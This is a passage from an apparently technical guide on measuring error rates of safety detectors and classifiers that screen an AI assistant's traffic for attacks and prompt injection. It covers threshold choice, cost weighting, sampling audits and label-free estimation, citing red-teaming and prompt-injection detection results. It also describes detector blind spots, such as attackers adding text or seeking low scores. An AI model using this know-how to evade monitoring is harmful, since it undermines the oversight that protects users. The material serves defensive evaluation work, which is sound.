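The last probe has 20 sets of weights, called heads, and adds up each head's highest token score. At the same threshold, it flagged 1.12% of short ordinary traffic and 82.14% of long ordinary traffic.

The length of the prompts could explain this difference. If one stretch of harmless text has a 1.12% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of m independent stretches does so is

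1 − (1 − 0.0112)^m

which reaches 82% at m = 153. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so they contained far more than 153 short prompts' worth of text if a short prompt has, say, 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring stretches of the same code tend to get similar scores, which may explain why the rate wasn't even higher.

The moving-average probe did worst on harmless multi-turn conversations about security, with a false-positive rate of 75.41%. The percentages reported for these conversations are consistent with a test set of only 61, so that rate would be 46 of 61. The selected probe's rate of 11.48% would be 7 of 61, with a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 22%.

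To turn such results into a deployment FPR, the team has to weight each type by its share of harmless traffic:

FPR = Σ_k (share of type k) · (FPR on type k)

Suppose the invented traffic consists of 96% short ordinary conversations, 3% long ones and 1% short questions about defensive security. With the selected probe's rates, the overall FPR would be 0.96 · 0.7% + 0.03 · 1.23% + 0.01 · 6.71% ≈ 0.78%, or about 7,800 false alarms a day. A simple average of the three rates would be 2.9%, because it weights the three types equally, which doesn't match any real traffic.

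### Setting the threshold on deployment traffic

The team can avoid most of these problems by setting the threshold on its own traffic. It needs no labels for this, because nearly all the traffic is harmless:

1. Decide how many flags a day the next stage can handle, say 1,000.
2. Run the detector on 1,000,000 recent conversations without acting on the scores.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold just below the 1,000th highest.
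4. Check the flag rate on traffic from different days.

The flag rate is the share of all conversations that the detector flags, including real attacks:

flag rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Solving for the FPR gives

FPR = ( flag rate − π · TPR ) / (1 − π)

The team doesn't know the TPR on real attacks, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

(flag rate − π) / (1 − π) ≤ FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

With a flag rate of 0.1% and a prevalence of 0.01%, the FPR must be between 0.090% and 0.100%. The width of this range is at most about the prevalence, so the bound is tight when attacks are much rarer than flags. At a flag rate of 0.02%, the bound would be looser, because the FPR could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.02%.

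The prevalence of 0.01% is an estimate. If it were really 0.05%, the FPR could be as low as 0.05%, but its upper limit would still be about 0.1%. Underestimating the prevalence therefore wouldn't cause us to miss a large number of false alarms. But we can learn almost nothing about the TPR from the flag rate, since any TPR from 0% to 100% is consistent with a flag rate of 0.1%.

The sample has to be large. With 1,000 flags in 1,000,000 conversations, chance alone makes the measured flag rate uncertain by about 6%, so the true rate is probably between 0.094% and 0.106%. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten flags, and the team's 100 labelled conversations would usually contain none, so the threshold set from those 100 could only be provisional. The team should also limit how many conversations each user or program contributes.

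This method also leaves the 50 expert-written attacks unused until the final test.

A correct overall flag rate can hide large differences between kinds of conversation. Suppose 3% of the traffic is long and the detector flags 1.12% of short conversations and 82.14% of long ones, as the probe with 20 heads did. The overall rate is 3.55%, and long conversations cause 69% of the flags. If the team raised the threshold until the overall flag rate was 0.1%, long conversations might account for nearly all the flags, and the threshold might be too strict to catch most attacks in short conversations.

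Separate thresholds for short and long conversations solve this problem, but a stricter threshold for long conversations misses more long attacks, and attackers can choose how much text to add. A better probe design may be the only way to reduce both false positives and missed attacks. The team should at least report a separate flag rate for users who work in defensive security, because the detector may interrupt them often even when the average flag rate is low.

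Some companies may prefer to recalculate the threshold automatically after launch, but it will then move with the traffic, including any traffic that attackers send.

### Refusal rates on Anthropic's traffic

Few developers publish error rates from real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) do so in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for Anthropic's detectors of conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On Anthropic's production traffic, the older system, which judges questions and answers separately, refused 0.073%, while the newer one, which reads each answer together with its question, refused 0.038%.

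Public logs therefore overstated refusals for both systems, perhaps because people discuss suspicious subjects more often in WildChat. The error was larger for one system than the other, so the two looked equally strict on WildChat even though one refused almost twice as many production queries.

The final system has a probe that reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in shadow deployment, where it processed real traffic and recorded its decisions without blocking anything. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The second classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of what it received. At the invented assistant's scale, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals a day.

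The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for an earlier system. That increase was measured on 5,000 random conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals, with a Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but much of it probably comes from differences in thresholds, models and traffic rather than from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design with their own thresholds, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the new classifiers used before the final system had refusal rates below 0.05%.

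The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The researchers used red teaming to measure protection against attacks. In about 198,000 attempts, the red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against the classifier that reads questions and answers together. These counts are so small that the difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance, but both had fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the older design.

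### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

If a team has no fixed limit on flags, it can choose the threshold by assigning costs to errors. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. They wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but considered occasional ones on hard negatives acceptable. With no hard negatives in the validation data, each probe's threshold minimised

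(50 · FPR + 5 · FNR) / 55

where FNR is the false negative rate. One additional percentage point of FPR costs as much as ten of FNR.

These weights apply to rates, and ordinary conversations vastly outnumber attacks. To find what the weights mean for single cases, write c_FP for the cost of one false alarm and c_FN for the cost of one missed attack. The expected cost per conversation is

c_FP · (1 − π) · FPR + c_FN · π · FNR

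The weight on false alarms divided by the weight on missed attacks must therefore equal c_FP · (1 − π) / (c_FN · π). With a ratio of 10 and the invented prevalence of 1 in 10,000, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If the weight on missed attacks were 1 instead of 5, the ratio would be 50, and one missed attack would count as much as only about 200 false alarms.

Suppose the invented team is considering these two thresholds:

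| Threshold | False alarms a day | Missed attacks a day | Weighted error, 50 and 5 | Weighted error, 50 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,000 | 25 | 2.45% | 0.69% |
| Lenient | 10,000 | 10 | 1.82% | 1.18% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one catches 15 more attacks but raises 8,000 more false alarms, or about 533 per extra attack caught. This is worthwhile if a missed attack does more harm than 533 false alarms. These numbers are easier to debate than abstract weights because the security team can judge how harmful an attack is, and the product team can judge how harmful it is to block a user wrongly.

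Different weights can also change which detector ranks first. With weights of 50, 5 and 2, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted test error, at 2.04%. When Kramár and colleagues reduced the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, Flash fell to eighth place with 1.32%, and a probe with 20 heads and a ten-token window came first with 0.87%. Flash has no threshold to adjust, so its underlying error rates stayed the same. The probe's threshold became stricter, which lowered its FPR on short ordinary traffic from 0.5% to 0.11% but raised its miss rate on attacks disguised by a language model from 50.58% to 69.84%.

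The researchers had first used the lower weight, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. Changing weights after seeing results makes it easier to favour a preferred detector, even unintentionally, but they disclosed the change and published both sets of results. They had also tried fixed limits on the FPR, which they found confusing because a tiny change could push a detector over the limit. A fixed limit is still the natural choice when a company has, say, five reviewers and can't hire more.

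### Comparing detectors at the same FPR

A TPR means little without the corresponding FPR. Fomin tested two ready-made classifiers for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input. Deepset's classifier caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but caught none of the harmful requests. ProtectAI had trained it to find injected instructions, which a plain request for harmful content doesn't contain. However, it also caught only 8% of the indirect attacks hidden in emails, documents and tool outputs.

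Prompted classifiers have the same problem. The TPR of Fomin's Llama model on indirect attacks ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the prompt's wording. The model caught 93% when prompted to act as a security analyst, but it also flagged 40.6% of one set of ordinary instructions and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. With three worked examples in the prompt, it caught 46.0% at an FPR of 3.5%, where the activation probe caught 68.2%.

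To make a fair comparison with a product that has no adjustable threshold, the evaluator first measures the product's FPR on harmless data. The evaluator then sets the other detector's threshold to give the same FPR on the same data and compares the TPRs. Fomin did this for his LODO probes, with these results:

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect attacks | Password extraction |
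|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Prompted Llama | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At its default threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and 66.7% of indirect attacks, far more than PromptGuard 2. But its false positive rate (FPR) was 6.8%, 17 times PromptGuard's 0.4%. When both were compared at an FPR of 0.4%, PromptGuard was clearly better on both kinds of attack. The paper's introduction claims that the probe beats all three products on indirect attacks at matched FPRs, but its results show that PromptGuard did better.

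The evaluator should compare detectors at the same FPR, chosen so that the deployment can tolerate it. In the invented assistant's traffic, an FPR of 3.0% would mean 30,000 false alarms a day, so the comparison with Llama Guard at that rate matters only if another check follows the detector. The comparison at 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 false alarms a day, is closer to a workable rate for a detector used alone.

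Two detectors with the same false positive rate (FPR) on one harmless dataset may have different FPRs on another. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and a separate classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The hypothetical team should therefore set its candidate detectors to flag the same share of its own traffic, then separately compare their false alarms on defensive-security questions.

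### The invented team's results

The invented team's prompted classifier can check 10,000 conversations a day, so the team sets the probe's threshold to flag 1% of traffic. It freezes both stages, tests them on the 50 expert-written attacks, and runs them for a week in shadow deployment. The probe flags 45 of the attacks, and the prompted classifier confirms 43 of those. On real traffic, the system would block 290 conversations a day. The team reports:

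- a block rate of 0.029%, which puts the FPR between 0.019% and 0.029% if the traffic contains about 100 attacks a day;
- a TPR of 86% on expert-written attacks, with an interval of 63% to 96% after allowing for shared templates;
- a precision of about 30%, if there are 100 attacks a day and they resemble the experts' attacks;
- a block rate of 0.6% on defensive-security conversations, about 20 times the average.

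The precision is the least certain of these figures. It ranges from 22% to 33% across the TPR's interval. But if there were only 20 attacks a day, the system would catch about 17 and precision would fall to 6%, with the same 290 blocks. At two minutes each, two reviewers could read all 290 and find out how many are real attacks.

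## Estimating deployment errors with few labels or none

The hypothetical team measured its TPR of 86% on attacks that experts wrote. To find out how many of its users' attacks the system misses, the team needs labels from real traffic, where attacks are so rare that random labelling hardly ever finds one. Some methods get more out of a few labels by carefully choosing which conversations to label. Others replace labels with an assumption about how deployment differs from the test data.

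### Sampling by score

Suppose the team buys another 800 labels and runs its probe alone, with a threshold that flags 1,000 of a day's 1,000,000 conversations. It sorts the conversations by score, divides them into three groups, and labels a random sample from each:

| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 16 | 80 |
| Next highest scores | 9,000 | 300 | 1 | 30 |
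| All others | 990,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

If group h has N_h conversations, and the team finds k_h attacks among n_h labelled ones, the estimated number of attacks in the group is N_h · k_h/n_h. The estimated TPR is the number of flagged attacks divided by the total:

TPR = 80 / (80 + 30 + 0) ≈ 73%

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It assumes only that the labels are right and that the team chose examples at random within each group, not that the scores are accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a poor classifier makes such an estimate less precise but can't bias it.

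Each labelled conversation stands for N_h/n_h conversations, which is 5 in the flagged group, 30 in the next and 3,300 in the last. If the team ignored these weights, it would count 16 flagged attacks out of 17 and report a TPR of 94%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, samples by score but leaves out the weights, partly because the weight of the lowest-scoring group would be extremely large. The resulting test set helps find difficult examples, but it can't give the TPR in deployment.

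The weighted estimate fails in the last group. By the rule of three, finding no attacks in 300 conversations is compatible with a share of up to 1%, or about 9,900 attacks. The TPR would then be 80/10,010, or under 1%. One attack among those 300 labels would have counted as 3,300 and lowered the estimate from 73% to 2.3%. The team may have good reasons to doubt that it receives 10,000 attacks a day, but those reasons don't come from the labels. To show that the last group contains at most 100 attacks, the team would have to label about 29,700 conversations and find no attacks, which would take about 990 hours at two minutes per conversation.

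The middle group adds more uncertainty. The Wilson interval for one attack in 300 corresponds to between 5 and 168 attacks in the whole group. Even if the last group contained no attacks, the TPR could be anywhere from about 32% to 94%.

The method works much better when harm is more common. Wei and colleagues tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of them toxic. Their simulated moderation system, a keyword filter, classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They wanted to estimate the share of toxic comments left after filtering, which was 4.1%, to within a fifth of its true value. Sorting the comments by a separate classifier's score reduced the number of labels needed by up to half compared with random sampling, although the worst set-ups gave no reduction.

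Random sampling needs about 1.96² · (1 − p)/(0.2² · p) labels to estimate a share p to that precision. For a share of 4.1%, that is about 2,200 labels. If the invented probe misses 30 attacks among 999,000 unflagged conversations, the share is 0.003% and the formula gives 3.2 million labels, which is more than three days' traffic. Labelling even half that many conversations wouldn't be feasible.

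Low-scoring groups add little error to the estimate when they contain almost no positives. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with firms. Paragraphs scoring below 0.6 were very rarely about wages. Over 1,000 repetitions, random sampling and sampling by score both gave an average recall estimate of about 95%, but the spread of the estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with 60 paragraphs sampled from each tenth of the score range.

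Attackers try to get low scores, so a safety detector's own score may be a poor way to sort the traffic. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small probes to predict when a safety classifier's verdict conflicts with a company's policy. On one dataset, probes using Llama-Guard-3's activations found 70% of the unsafe texts it had passed. Probes using only its confidence score found 22%, because it had confidently classified many of those texts as safe. The invented team could therefore sort its unflagged conversations by another detector's score, such as that of the guard model it decided not to use. Finding attacks this way can show that the TPR is low, but finding none doesn't show that it is high.

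Wei and colleagues recommend groups of equal size. That works for data in which 4% of comments are toxic, but it wouldn't work for the assistant's conversations, because with ten equal groups, the 9,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations would share a group with about 91,000 others.

### Why random audits measure false alarms better than misses

In a random audit of 800 conversations, nearly all are benign and can be used to test the FPR. At the assistant's prevalence, the audit contains only 0.08 attacks on average, which is too few to estimate the TPR.

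*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a random audit of a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed 600 of 20,000 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They checked for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and for whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. They found no missed cases, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. That rate is low, but it allows for up to 100 missed cases among the 20,000 conversations. If, hypothetically, 200 conversations had contained such signs, the chatbot could have missed half of them.

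An evaluator can avoid this problem for a rare group that is recognisable in advance, such as users who write in Indonesian, by drawing a fixed number of conversations from it. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that collecting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of the data may still mean screening about 25,000. Attacks are even harder to find, because nobody knows which conversations are attacks until someone has labelled them.

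### Active testing

Sampling by score uses a few fixed groups. Active testing gives every conversation its own probability of being labelled, and makes that probability higher where the detector is more likely to be wrong. Write q_i for the probability that a draw picks conversation i out of N, and L_i for the loss on it. In the simplest version, with M draws, the estimated risk is

R̂ = (1/M) · Σ_i L_i / (N · q_i)

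where the sum runs over the drawn conversations. Dividing by q_i cancels the preference for difficult ones, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every conversation that might contain an error has some chance of selection. Without that correction, the detector would look worse than it is. *Active Testing* (2021), which introduced the name, treats this selection bias as the main difficulty of the approach.

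The variance of the estimate is lowest when q_i, the probability of choosing conversation i to label, is proportional to the square root of that conversation's expected squared loss. When the loss is 0 or 1, the expected squared loss is the probability of an error. If the detector has a 4% chance of being wrong on one conversation and a 0.01% chance on another, the evaluator should be 20 times as likely to label the first.

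These probabilities are unknown, so a second model, called a surrogate, estimates them. In *Active Testing*, the surrogate learns from the test labels collected so far and can correct for the tested model's overconfidence. Retraining it after every few labels takes a lot of computation for large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead used a fixed surrogate, a language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt. This surrogate could be smaller than the tested model and still reduce the number of labels needed. The paper also introduced a way to estimate, from a single run, how well the method is working.

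When the evaluator works with groups, the equivalent rule is Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to

N_h · √( p_h · (1 − p_h) )

where p_h is the share of positives in the group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports results close to those of an ideal allocation based on the true values, and better than those of uniform sampling. Its tests used ordinary language and image benchmarks, where errors are presumably much more common than one in 10,000.

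For the invented team, the allocation depends mostly on how many attacks it guesses are in the last group. If the team assumes that the group's 990,000 conversations contain ten attacks, the rule assigns 55 of the 800 labels to the flagged group, 106 to the next and 639 to the last. The chance that those 639 labelled conversations include any of the ten attacks is less than 1%. If the team assumes that the last group contains no attacks, the rule assigns it no labels, so the team can't find out if the assumption is wrong. To guard against this, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each group's trial sample.

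A similar problem arises if the surrogate misses the same attacks as the detector, because those attacks then have very low selection probabilities. The estimate remains unbiased, but most audits will include none of these attacks and underestimate the number of misses, while an occasional audit will include one and greatly overestimate it. Choosing half of the labelled conversations uniformly at random limits these errors, because no conversation can then have more than twice the weight it would have in a fully uniform audit.

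*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared several sampling designs on seven collections of online conversations that people had fully labelled. It simulated 500 audits for each design and budget, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true value. They did so less than 90% of the time in 47 combinations of setting and budget under uniform sampling, 12 under stratified sampling, and 9 under an equal mix of active and uniform sampling. Stratified sampling and the active-uniform mix therefore made the intervals more reliable, but some were still too narrow.

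### Importance weighting

An evaluator who already has a labelled test set can change the weight of each example instead of collecting new ones. Write p_training(x) for the distribution that the labelled examples came from. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_training(x)

and the estimated risk is (1/n) · Σ_i w(x_i) · L_i. The weighting works because multiplying p_training(x) by w(x) gives p_deployment(x), so the weighted average over old data has the same expected value as a plain average over deployment data. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) sets out the two assumptions. The first is covariate shift, meaning that the same text has the same chance of being harmful in both places. The second is that every kind of input found in deployment also occurs in the labelled data.

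Suppose an evaluator has 500 labelled harmless conversations, 480 short and 20 long, and half of the deployment traffic is long. A short conversation has a weight of 0.50/0.96 ≈ 0.52 and a long one has a weight of 0.50/0.04 = 12.5. If the detector flags 12 of the short conversations and four of the long ones, the unweighted FPR is 16/500 = 3.2%. The weighted FPR is

(12 · 0.52 + 4 · 12.5) / 500 ≈ 11%

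Most of that figure depends on only 20 conversations. The effective sample size is a rough measure of how much information remains:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 500² / 3,255 ≈ 77

The weighted estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 77 ordinary deployment examples. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) shows that the spread of the weights grows sharply as the labelled data cover a narrower part of the deployment distribution.

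If the test set contained no long conversations, no weighting could help. The 500 short ones would all have the same weight, so the rescaled estimate would be the FPR on short conversations alone. The effective sample size would be 500 out of 500, which would not reveal the problem. A better check is the average weight, which should be close to 1. Here it would be 0.5, because the test set covers only half of the deployment traffic.

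With real text, the evaluator has to estimate the weights. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell labelled examples from deployment examples. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) gives the formula

w(x) = [ P(deployment | x) / P(labelled | x) ] · ( N_labelled / N_deployment )

where N_labelled and N_deployment are the numbers of examples from each side. It then limits extreme weights to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Limits of this kind reduce the variance but can remove the correction. In the example above, only 4% of the labelled conversations are long, so the 95th percentile of their weights is 0.52. Cutting the long conversations' weights to 0.52 would bring the estimate back to 3.2% after rescaling.

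The classifier may also separate the two sides too well. Fomin's could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from. If the classifier's predicted probabilities are all near 0 or 1, the weights will be either close to zero or enormous. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the variance can rise sharply with the number of features. It is safer to weight by a few features that affect the detector's errors, such as length and language. If these features are used to sort the texts into groups, the calculation is the same as multiplying each group's FPR by its share of the traffic and adding the results.

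Importance weighting is much less useful for estimating misses, because correcting the TPR requires knowing the distribution of real attacks, and unlabelled traffic provides almost no information about that distribution.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the detector's TPR and FPR are the same in deployment as in the test, so the team can solve the flag-rate identity for the prevalence:

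prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended the idea to any number of classes. The method uses labelled data to measure how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class. It puts these rates in a matrix and uses the matrix's inverse to estimate the true class proportions from the predicted ones. The classifier may be biased or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix has an inverse. With two classes, this means that the TPR and FPR must differ.

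The correction works well for common labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a language model that grades answers, accepting 90% of correct ones and 30% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 60% of all answers, the corrected estimate of the share that are correct is (60% − 30%)/(90% − 30%) = 50%. If the model actually accepted 29% of incorrect answers instead of 30%, the estimate would change by less than one percentage point.

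For rare attacks, the same formula is extremely sensitive. Suppose the invented detector flags 0.11% of traffic and has a TPR of 90%:

| Assumed FPR | Estimated prevalence | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.011% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 0.067% | 55% |
| 0.12% | −0.011% | impossible |

A difference of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate (FPR) changes the estimated number of attacks sixfold. Measuring an FPR of 0.10% to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 1.5 million labelled harmless conversations. The team couldn't avoid this labelling by treating all its traffic as harmless, because the FPR would then equal the flag rate and the estimated prevalence would be zero. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes the general problem that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify slight errors in it.

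*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch of conversations, the language model checking the agents flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the formula cannot give a positive prevalence, whatever the checker's error rates.

Another method estimates prevalence without a fixed threshold. It starts with a guess, adjusts every score to that prevalence with the odds formula from the last section, averages the adjusted scores to get a new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) counts this and the matrix method as the leading approaches that work with an existing classifier. It also points out that the iterative method needs the classifier's probabilities to be reasonably accurate on the new data, an assumption that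 later papers rarely mention.

None of these corrections can reveal a drop in the TPR, because they assume that it hasn't changed. If attackers reworded their requests and the TPR fell from 90% to 45%, the number of flagged attacks would halve, and so would the formula's estimate of how many attacks there were. The team can instead estimate the precision by labelling 200 flagged conversations. If 16 are attacks, the estimated precision is 8%, with an interval of 5% to 13%. This estimate requires no assumption about label shift.

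### Prediction-powered inference

A language model can label far more conversations than people can, but its mistakes bias any average of its labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure and remove that bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula

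θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) · Σ_j (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

where p̂ is the share of all examples that the model, known as a judge, calls positive. For each of the m examples that people have also labelled, Ŷ_j is the judge's label and Y_j is the human one. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the human-labelled examples are a random sample of the same data.

Suppose the invented probe flags 10,000 conversations over ten days, and the judge classifies 12% of them as attacks. People then label a random sample of 400. The judge classifies 50 of the 400 as attacks, but people find that 20 of those 50 are harmless and that the judge missed four attacks, so the sample contains 30 + 4 = 34 attacks. The judge's mean error is therefore (50 − 34)/400 = 4 percentage points, and subtracting it from 12% gives a corrected share of 8%.

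The standard error is about 1.25 points, compared with 1.4 for the human labels alone. Adding about 100 human labels would have reduced it by the same amount. If the judge had made eight errors on the 400 conversations instead of 24, the standard error would have been about 0.8 points, as if people had labelled about 1,300 conversations. The gain depends on how much the judge's errors vary, because those errors are estimated from the human labels.

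The method fails when the team uses it to count attacks in all its traffic. Suppose the judge flags 0.1% of 1,000,000 conversations as attacks, and people label a random 800 of the million and find no attacks. If the judge flagged none of those 800, the correction is zero and the estimate is 1,000 attacks. If it flagged one, the correction subtracts 1/800, or 0.125%, and the estimate is −250 attacks. Both outcomes are quite likely. If 0.01% of conversations are attacks, the judge can improve on human labels alone only if it is wrong on fewer than about one in 10,000 conversations.

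A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a number λ, which it chooses from the data:

θ̂ = λ · p̂ + (1/m) · Σ_j (Y_j − λ · Ŷ_j)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the plain average of the human labels. A useless judge therefore adds little error to the estimate, but rare positives remain a problem. In the simulated audits in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, PPI++'s 95% intervals contained the true value only 80.0% of the time in the worst case, about the same as with uniform sampling (80.8%).

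The human labels also have to come from the traffic being evaluated. The judge's mean error on the 50 expert-written attacks can't correct its labels on real users' conversations, because the judge may make different mistakes there.

### Estimates from the detector's confidence

Some companies promise customers that nobody will read their conversations, so their evaluators may have no deployment labels at all. One option is to use the detector's own confidence. If a detector is 90% sure of each of 1,000 verdicts and its probabilities are well calibrated, about 900 of them are right. In general,

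estimated accuracy = (1/n) · Σ_i c_i

where c_i is the probability that verdict i is correct. Sandoval and Topcu prove this separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Among verdicts with a confidence of c, a share c is correct by the definition of calibration, so averaging over all values of c gives the overall share. The proof requires calibration on current traffic, and they note that drift can destroy it.

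Estimating misses this way requires very accurate probabilities. If the invented probe's probabilities average 8% over the 1,000 flagged conversations and 0.003% over the 999,000 others, the estimate is 80 caught attacks, 30 missed ones and a TPR of 73%. If the average for unflagged conversations were 0.03% instead, the estimate would be 300 misses and a TPR of 21%. On data like their training data, Sandoval and Topcu's probes had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) of 0.011 to 0.014. That is good by normal standards but more than 100 times the prevalence of attacks in the assistant's conversations.

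Calibration is usually much worse on unfamiliar data. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was right, and tested them with LODO on 13 safety datasets. The lowest calibration error was 0.206, for Phi-4 judging OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Always assuming that this guardrail was right would have given an error of 0.307. Phi-4 therefore improved on that baseline, but its probabilities were still off by about 20 percentage points on average.

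The same models were more useful for ranking verdicts. Phi-4's scores separated that guardrail's right and wrong verdicts with an average AUROC of 0.78. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that their method is good for deciding which verdicts to trust but not necessarily for estimating overall accuracy. A team that is allowed to read a few conversations could combine such a ranking with sampling by score, which doesn't need calibrated probabilities.

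Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), is meant to correct for overconfidence. It uses labelled data to choose a confidence level t such that the share of examples above t equals the detector's accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy in deployment as the share of unlabelled deployment examples above t. For example, suppose a detector is right on 95% of its validation data, and 95% of its verdicts there have confidence above 0.8. Then t is 0.8. If 90% of its verdicts in deployment have confidence above 0.8, its estimated accuracy there is 90%.

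In Garg and colleagues' experiments, mostly on images, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. ATC assumes that the link between low confidence and errors stays the same. In Sandoval and Topcu's study, the share of low-confidence verdicts rose from 6.1% to 7.3% between two parts of a stream with no drift, which set off an ATC-based alarm in all 90 runs. These were reruns of one stream, not independent tests. An error of about one percentage point may be acceptable in an accuracy estimate, but it would hide every attack in the invented assistant's traffic.

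A detector can also become less accurate without becoming less confident. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text on 10,000 samples from unfamiliar subject areas. On 99.4% of them, its score was at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, so an accuracy estimate based on average confidence would have been about 95% or higher. Yet at a usable threshold, it labelled most of the human-written texts as machine-written.

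### Agreement between models

If two detectors disagree on 3% of conversations, their error rates must add up to at least 3%, because at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree. This lower limit needs no assumptions, but there is no similar upper limit, because both detectors can be wrong when they agree.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement to estimate accuracy itself. For many neural networks, accuracy on new data is roughly a straight-line function of accuracy on the original test data. The paper found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows nearly the same line. Since agreement needs no labels, the evaluator can fit the line to agreement and then use it to predict accuracy:

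accuracy in deployment ≈ a · (accuracy on test data) + b

Suppose one pair of detectors agrees on 96% of test data and 88% of deployment data, and another pair agrees on 90% and 76%. The line through these two points has slope a = 2 and intercept b = −104 percentage points. For a detector with 93% test accuracy, this line predicts a deployment accuracy of 2 · 93 − 104 = 82%. In practice, evaluators would use many pairs and should check that their agreement rates lie close to a line.

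The researchers don't claim that the pattern is universal, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an exception. Changing the proportion of images with a lot of blue changed how often rare features appeared, and agreement no longer matched accuracy. Safety detectors could fail similarly if they were all trained on the same public datasets. Two probes that average over tokens will also agree with each other when both wrongly classify an attack in a 50,000-token document as harmless.

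Even a perfect accuracy estimate would be of little use for rare attacks, because missing all 100 of the day's attacks would lower the invented detector's accuracy by only 0.01 points. If detectors' verdicts changed only on those attacks, their rate of agreement across all traffic would also change by at most 0.01 points. The conversations on which detectors disagree are still good candidates for labelling.

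### Why no method without labels works for every shift

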